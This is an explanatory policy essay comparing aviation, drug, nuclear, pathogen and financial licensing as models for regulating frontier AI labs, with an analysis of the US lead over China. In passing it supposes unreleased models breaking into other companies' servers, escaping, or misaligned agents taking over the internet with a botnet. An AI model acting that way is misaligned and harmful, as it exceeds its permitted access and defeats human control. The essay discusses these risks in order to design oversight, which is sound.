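The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. Four such representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and had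 found the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they felt "undue pressure".

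The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the limitations of that process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA says it has never let companies certify themselves, and that its own experts flew tests of the flight controls, including MCAS, during a certification that took about five years. However, those tests were of limited use if nobody had told the FAA what to look for.

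Replacing Boeing's representatives with government staff might not have been enough either, because the committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. Since 2022 the FAA has required manufacturers to report and investigate any interference with employees who do work on the FAA's behalf. A panel of 24 experts made another 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA in 2024.

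An AI regulator would probably have to delegate too, since so few people understand frontier models. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants would improve on Boeing's representatives because they wouldn't work for the company they assess, but they would need the right to see changes made after their tests. A lab could also present a much more capable model as a minor update to an approved one, much as Boeing did with MCAS. The regulator should therefore measure the updated model's capabilities to decide whether it needs to be tested again.

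Regulators also still needed the power to ground aircraft they had certified. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

### Free in the laboratory, regulated in people

Medicine gives developers the most freedom at the start. A company can make a new compound and test it on cells and animals without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though it must follow other rules, such as those on animal welfare.

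Before the first human trial, the company must submit an investigational new drug application with the results of the animal studies, manufacturing details, and a plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to review it. If the FDA doesn't put the trial on hold and an ethics board has approved it, the company may begin. The FDA can still stop the trial later if a danger appears. These requirements also apply when the volunteers are the company's own employees.

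Trials usually start with a few dozen people and may end with thousands. The company runs them, or pays someone else to, and then applies for permission to sell the drug. After a 60-day initial check, the FDA aims to decide on a standard new-drug application within ten months, or a priority one within six. Amodei estimates that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the whole regulatory process.

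Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, like the FDA's model because the regulator is involved at every stage, so unpleasant surprises after approval are less likely. The Trump administration doesn't like it. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to TechCentral. But most objections to drug-style approval concern the long wait before sale. The FDA's 30-day review before human trials is much lighter, and is the part relevant to labs' use of their own unreleased models.

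To copy the rule for drug trials, Congress would have to decide which step in AI development corresponds to the first human dose. The better equivalent is the moment when a lab lets a model act on systems that could affect outsiders, or gives it work that could shape the next model. If Congress chose release instead, labs could use their unreleased models however they liked, and such a model, unlike a compound in a chemist's freezer, could break into another company's servers. A lab could file its plans and start after 30 days unless officials objected. That would give officials a chance to review the plans, and the wait would be shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes.

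### Reactors that sell nothing

Nuclear licensing starts even earlier, because the Atomic Energy Act forbids private companies and universities to possess plutonium or enriched uranium without a licence. They also need permission to build a reactor and to operate it, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can grant one at a time or in a combined licence. Universities need licences for the research reactors they use for experiments and teaching.

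A recent example is Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee that Kairos Power designed to produce heat but no electricity. Kairos applied for a construction permit in September 2021 and received it in December 2023, but still needed a separate licence to operate the reactor.

Commercial projects have taken longer. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia waited almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, for licences to build and run two reactors. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for the NRC. The technical review then took about three and a half years, and approval of the design didn't give anybody permission to build a reactor. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors.

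The applicant does the safety analysis and the NRC checks it. The NRC also stations inspectors at operating power plants, where they can watch daily work for years. This arrangement is probably the closest precedent for embedded evaluators at AI labs, and it avoids Boeing's conflict of interest because the government employs the inspectors.

The NRC requires reactors to have features that prevent accidents or limit the damage. Mark and Scher suggest AI equivalents, such as keeping a system off outside networks and preventing anyone from copying its weights out of the lab. Those requirements would make sense for a model the company never plans to release.

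### Keeping a dangerous pathogen

The rules on pathogens once had the same gap that export controls have for AI. A 1996 law regulated the transfer of certain dangerous agents between laboratories, but not their possession. In the autumn of 2001, posted letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. Congress then extended the law to possession and use. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before he could be tried.

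Under the resulting select agent rules, the Department of Agriculture and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention keep lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register to work with one, and the registration lasts up to three years. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The laboratory must also have plans for security, safety and emergencies, allow inspections, and report any theft, loss or release. Having a listed agent without registration can lead to up to five years in prison.

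A registered laboratory still needs specific approval for some of the most dangerous work, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. But a hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample doesn't have to register if it reports the discovery and destroys or transfers the sample within seven days.

Under this regime, the regulator assumes that the anthrax bacterium is dangerous and checks whether the laboratory can contain it. This is much easier to inspect than whether the bacterium is safe, which is the problem with licences based on safety cases.

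Inspection can still fail. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax bacteria for about a decade, thinking they were dead. The laboratory had official permission to hold the bacteria, but its method of killing them was unreliable and its checks missed the survivors. AI labs could make a similar mistake by assuming a test environment is closed when it isn't.

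### A private regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body on which Hassabis modelled his proposal, gets its money from the industry it regulates, according to TechCentral. A firm generally has to join FINRA before it can trade shares for customers, and FINRA normally has 180 days to decide on an application. FINRA sets exams for brokers, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

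FINRA doesn't test whether a share is a safe investment, so it has little experience of anything like model testing. It also offers little guidance on labs' use of their own unreleased models, because people who trade only with their own money usually don't have to join, although FINRA does examine its members' own finances.

A private AI regulator might also struggle to act quickly. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a private body could test models, but a government agency might have to approve any order to shut down a company.

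### The regimes compared

The times below are typical or official figures for the permission itself, unless the table states otherwise.

| Regime | What triggers permission | Who tests | How long it takes | Is in-house use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft prototype | First flight | Manufacturer, within FAA limits | No standard period; certificate lasts up to 3 years | Yes |
| Aircraft design | Approval of the design for production and normal service | Manufacturer and FAA | 5–9 years for a new type | Prototype certificate covers test flights |
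| Drug trial | First dose in a person | Company; FDA reviews | 30 days | Yes for human tests, no for laboratory work |
| Drug marketing | Sale | Company; FDA reviews | 6–10 months after a 60-day check | No |
| Nuclear | Possessing the material; building or running a reactor | Applicant; NRC reviews and inspects | About 2–4 years in the cases above | Yes |
| Pathogens | Possession, use or transfer | Laboratory; government inspects | No fixed deadline; registration lasts up to 3 years | Yes |
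| Finance | Trading for customers | FINRA examines firms and brokers | Up to 180 days | Mostly no |

### Where AI differs

Security before release is more important for AI than for aircraft, because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and the owner may not notice. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX because airlines knew where every aircraft was. Nuclear regulators benefit because enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make. Pathogens are more similar to AI models, since a tiny stolen sample can grow into a large supply. But growing and handling a pathogen takes skill, whereas running a stolen model takes only enough computing power.

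Chips are easier to count than copies of a model. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. Before the United States had an official secrecy system for atomic research, physicists withheld papers that could help Germany build a bomb. One of these papers reported that graphite worked well in reactors. German scientists, whose own measurement of graphite was wrong, kept using heavy water and never had enough of it. Keeping one result secret can therefore matter, but requiring a licence to run a model wouldn't stop a competitor from discovering the same algorithm independently.

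Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An approval process that took five years, or even one, would be too slow for models that arrive this quickly. Mark and Scher expect slow administrative procedure to be one of the largest obstacles to AI licensing.

However, much of the time in older regimes is spent on steps that AI regulators wouldn't have to wait for, such as building a prototype or following patients for months. A regulator could also license the parts of a lab that change slowly (the building, the security system and the staff) for three years, as the pathogen rules do, and then review each new model in days or weeks.

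**There is no agreed failure rate for AI.** The AI Futures Project compares the FAA's figure of one in a billion per hour for a single failure condition with its own example of a risk cap, 1 percent per company per month. At about 730 hours a month, the cap works out at roughly 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, or about 14,000 times the FAA's figure. The fairer comparison is with the goal of one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems, and the cap is still about 140 times that. An AI catastrophe could also disempower or kill everybody, while nearly all air crashes kill hundreds at most.

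The group chose such a high number because it doubts that companies could easily get below it during very rapid progress. Engineers can measure how often a valve or sensor fails, but nobody can calculate how often superhuman models escape, because there is no record of many such models. Even in aviation, these measurements can fall short. The MAX's worst fault was a design that depended on one sensor, combined with a wrong assumption about how pilots would react. AI failures are likely to resemble that more than a worn-out part. Until there is better evidence, a regulator would do better to require specific protections than to set a numerical limit.

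**Building the successor.** Aviation has a rule for design tools, though it has no direct equivalent of an AI model that builds its successor. FAA guidance on aircraft software includes "tool qualification", under which a manufacturer that relies on a software tool's output without checking it must first show that the tool is dependable. An AI model that writes training code nobody reads is a tool of this kind. The aviation rule applies only because the manufacturer eventually wants a certificate for the aircraft, so a direct copy of the rule would not cover a lab that never released the successor.

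The pathogen rules are a more useful precedent for regulating how labs use their unreleased models, because they require approval for certain experiments that would make a pathogen more dangerous, even if it never leaves the building. Using a frontier model to create a more capable one raises much the same concern.

### The best fit for internal use

The select agent rules therefore fit internal use best, and regulators could borrow some details from experimental aircraft certificates. A lab above a certain threshold would register, show that it could protect its weights, and have the government vet staff with access to the weights or to versions without safeguards. For each new model, the lab would file the purpose and length of its tests and the systems the model could reach. After the tests, it could use the model for ordinary office work. Using the model to build its successor would require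 separate approval or a waiting period like those Amodei and others propose.

A rule like the seven-day rule for hospitals could apply when a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected. The lab could keep the weights locked away while it reported the discovery and applied for permission, so it would not be committing a crime as soon as training finished.

The government knows which viruses to list, but each frontier model is new, so the law would need a trigger based on computing power, spending or tested capability, all of which have gaps. Only a few specialists in a laboratory need to handle a pathogen, whereas thousands of a company's employees may want to use a new model, and the company benefits largely from letting them. Requiring the FBI to check everyone who uses the model for routine work would be very expensive and add little safety. It would make more sense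 to vet only the people who can copy the weights, switch off the safeguards or use the model to develop its successor.

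## Whether licensing would cost the United States its lead over China

A licence requirement would slow American labs at least a little without restricting Chinese labs. David Sacks raised this objection in July 2026, after the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released a strong model, Kimi K3. He argued that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace, saying "whoever wins AI wins", which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

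The opposing view is that Chinese labs would have less to learn from if American labs slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. They train on the answers of American models, use methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy specialised training data a few months later at a much lower price. Which view is right depends on how large the American lead is and how much of China's progress comes from the United States.

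### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the US lead measure how long a Chinese model takes to match an earlier American one. The research group Epoch AI measures this with an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran its own tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Britain's AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. Stanford University's AI Index instead measures the performance gap between American and Chinese models, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The AI Futures Project gives its own judgement.

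| Estimate | Gap | Range or trend |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023 | Between 4 and 14 months |
| CAISI | About 8 months | Widening |
| AI Security Institute | 4–7 months | Down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Stanford | 2.7 percent in March 2026 | "Effectively closed" |
| AI Futures Project | 4–8 months | Not given |

Converting Stanford's 2.7 percent gap into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. The gap also varies by subject. Kimi K3 topped a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, but it scored only 32.2 percent on tests of hacking ability, where the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The hacking result matters more for a licensing law concerned with cyberattacks.

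Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the American lead. The gap may also have grown this autumn. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, suggested it could reach nine months.

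Estimates of how long China would need to catch up if American labs stopped are much more speculative. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, which is longer than the present gap because Chinese labs would have no new American models or methods to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates 13 to 14 months, based on a calculation by IFP. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures.

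The result is sensitive to the sixteenfold figure. If that advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives a leading American lab only about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. By the same arithmetic, that would be worth just under six months, which is already close to the observed gap. Distillation would then explain very little of China's position, and Chinese labs might need only six months or so to catch up. (For the two countries as a whole, Parrack puts the ratio at nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one.)

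In May, Anthropic put the best American models "at least several months" ahead of China's and called such estimates uncertain (Anthropic, *2028*, 2026). The six to twelve months in Amodei's September essay is his guess at how soon a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, not an estimate of the American lead.

### What a slowdown would cost

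A regulator could hold each model back from the public for six months while American labs keep building at full speed. ChinaTalk expects the real gap would then stay about the same or even widen, because Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from each model. Limits on computing power or automated AI research would shrink the lead, though perhaps by less than expected. By the arithmetic above, a lab that gave up half its computing power would lose a little over three months.

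A waiting period before internal use could reduce the US lead more. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese labs kept up their present pace, that delay could erase a four-month lead or about half of an eight-month one. The US would lose less of its lead if Chinese labs slowed down too.

Whether Chinese labs would slow down depends partly on how much they can still learn through distillation. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling its models through 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If so, delaying a release would take less away from Chinese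 labs than ChinaTalk's six-month example assumes. But these defences work largely by hiding a model's reasoning. Customers can still see the code it writes and many of the actions it takes, and a rival can train on those.

Theft could wipe out the lead however fast American labs go. The AI Futures Project warns that if they race to superhuman AI with their present security, China might obtain it almost immediately afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it gets there. Parrack agrees, and adds that haste also causes delays, since forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. This strengthens the case for putting security conditions in a licence, because delay alone would leave the weights as easy to steal as before.

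The AI Futures Project also argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese labs came close to overtaking it. Officials would first have to decide how small a lead should trigger this. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Without an agreed figure, opponents of regulation can call any lead too small. Congress could set one in law, for instance by letting the regulator shorten its waiting periods if independent tests put the gap below three months.

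### What chip controls add

A Chinese lab can copy a training method or even steal a model, but it still needs chips to train the next one and to serve large numbers of users. The United States therefore restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that cheap power can't replace missing chips. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls, together with action against distillation, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. (It competes with Chinese labs, so it would benefit commercially.)

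Critics reply that the controls have already failed. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and that the restrictions pushed China to build a cheaper, open alternative. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap fell from 12–14 months to two or three months over a similar period, which is lower than most of the estimates above. Chip controls didn't stop Chinese labs from narrowing the gap, but the labs might have narrowed it faster without them.

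Enforcement has also been weak. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes smuggling through Southeast Asia and Chinese companies renting American chips in data centres there. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on rented chips this autumn, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has postponed releases because it has less access to rented chips. That is early evidence that the controls work better without the rental loophole. Washington may hesitate to go much further, because Beijing could restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons makers need.

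Amodei wants domestic regulation and stricter chip controls, and supports the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts, according to thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. His company, Anthropic, objected when the government restricted foreign access to its models in June, which is consistent with supporting chip controls. Chip controls limit what Chinese labs can train, while the June order cut off ordinary customers in allied countries. A company can also close a suspicious customer's account, but it can't take back a chip it has sold. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, said it already bars customers in China and majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

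Chip controls help the United States adopt licensing without losing its lead over China. If the controls slow Chinese labs more than licensing slows American ones, the lead grows even as American labs take more care.

### Foreign customers after June

The order alarmed allied governments. A European Commission spokesperson said the Anthropic case underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, wanted Europe to reserve its market mainly for European technology and build its own frontier AI. At the G7 summit in France, Lutnick offered "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest American models. CEPA warns that this would turn access into a favour that Washington could withdraw.

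Competitors quickly used the order in their marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser see three launches as responses to it: Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen.

It is much harder to show that customers switched. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. They published that figure on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so it mostly reflects earlier growth. Asia Society was already citing OpenRouter's April ranking as evidence against the chip controls.

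Price is a more obvious explanation for the growth. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini in five of CAISI's seven tests, according to The Decoder. OpenRouter's data also leaves out customers who buy directly from a lab, and Anthropic said in May that large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier ones. There is good evidence that the order damaged trust, but no published figure seems to isolate its effect on sales.

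### How an American law could reach foreign labs

Congress could require a licence for any frontier model that a company offers to American customers, wherever the company trained it. Hassabis's plan would eventually work this way, and China already has such a rule. Every public AI service there must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. That weakens the claim that Chinese labs face no rules. But the Chinese reviews also enforce political censorship, and Anthropic says that by 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results.

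A condition on market access would work best against hosted services. Congress could also forbid American cloud companies from running an unlicensed foreign model. That would affect firms such as Cursor, which built its coding model on a Chinese open-weight one. Neither measure could stop people abroad from downloading the weights, or a Chinese lab from using a dangerous model internally. A lab with few American customers would lose little by ignoring the condition.

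Belfield would use the supply of chips instead. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certification couldn't import advanced chips. Manufacturers would give every chip a unique identity, and inspectors would later make random checks that chips were where their owners said. This is feasible because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies in the world.

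This would give Washington considerable influence over countries that want to build large data centres with American chips. It would have less influence over China, which already can't buy the best chips and has discouraged its labs from buying the Nvidia H200 chips that Trump is willing to sell. To give Beijing a reason to regulate, the United States would have to offer chips that it now withholds to protect its lead.

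The remaining option is an agreement with China. Amodei has suggested four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The column compares the problem of verifying an agreement to that of the 1963 nuclear test ban, which prohibited tests everywhere except underground, because other countries couldn't detect underground tests from a distance. Training is also hard to detect, since a data centre that is training a new model looks from outside like one that is answering users' questions.

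Limits on release should be easier to agree on for this reason. Each country could see which models the other's companies sold or published, and could test whether they help people make viruses or carry out cyberattacks. Neither would have to admit inspectors to its labs or stop developing more capable models. Both already review some models before release, although the American reviews are voluntary. China might still resist limits on open weights, which help its companies win users abroad. An agreement on release would also leave both countries free to use their most dangerous models in secret.

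An agreement on development would need far more intrusive checks. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would prohibit rapid automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that data centres that train frontier models would have to publish their methods. If the deal collapsed, computing power added after the deal began would be destroyed, for example with kill switches that the rival country controlled. Lifland would have the United States pause first to show China it was serious, then negotiate. If China refused, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

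Neither government seems close to such a deal. Trump has refused to slow down, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. But in September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.
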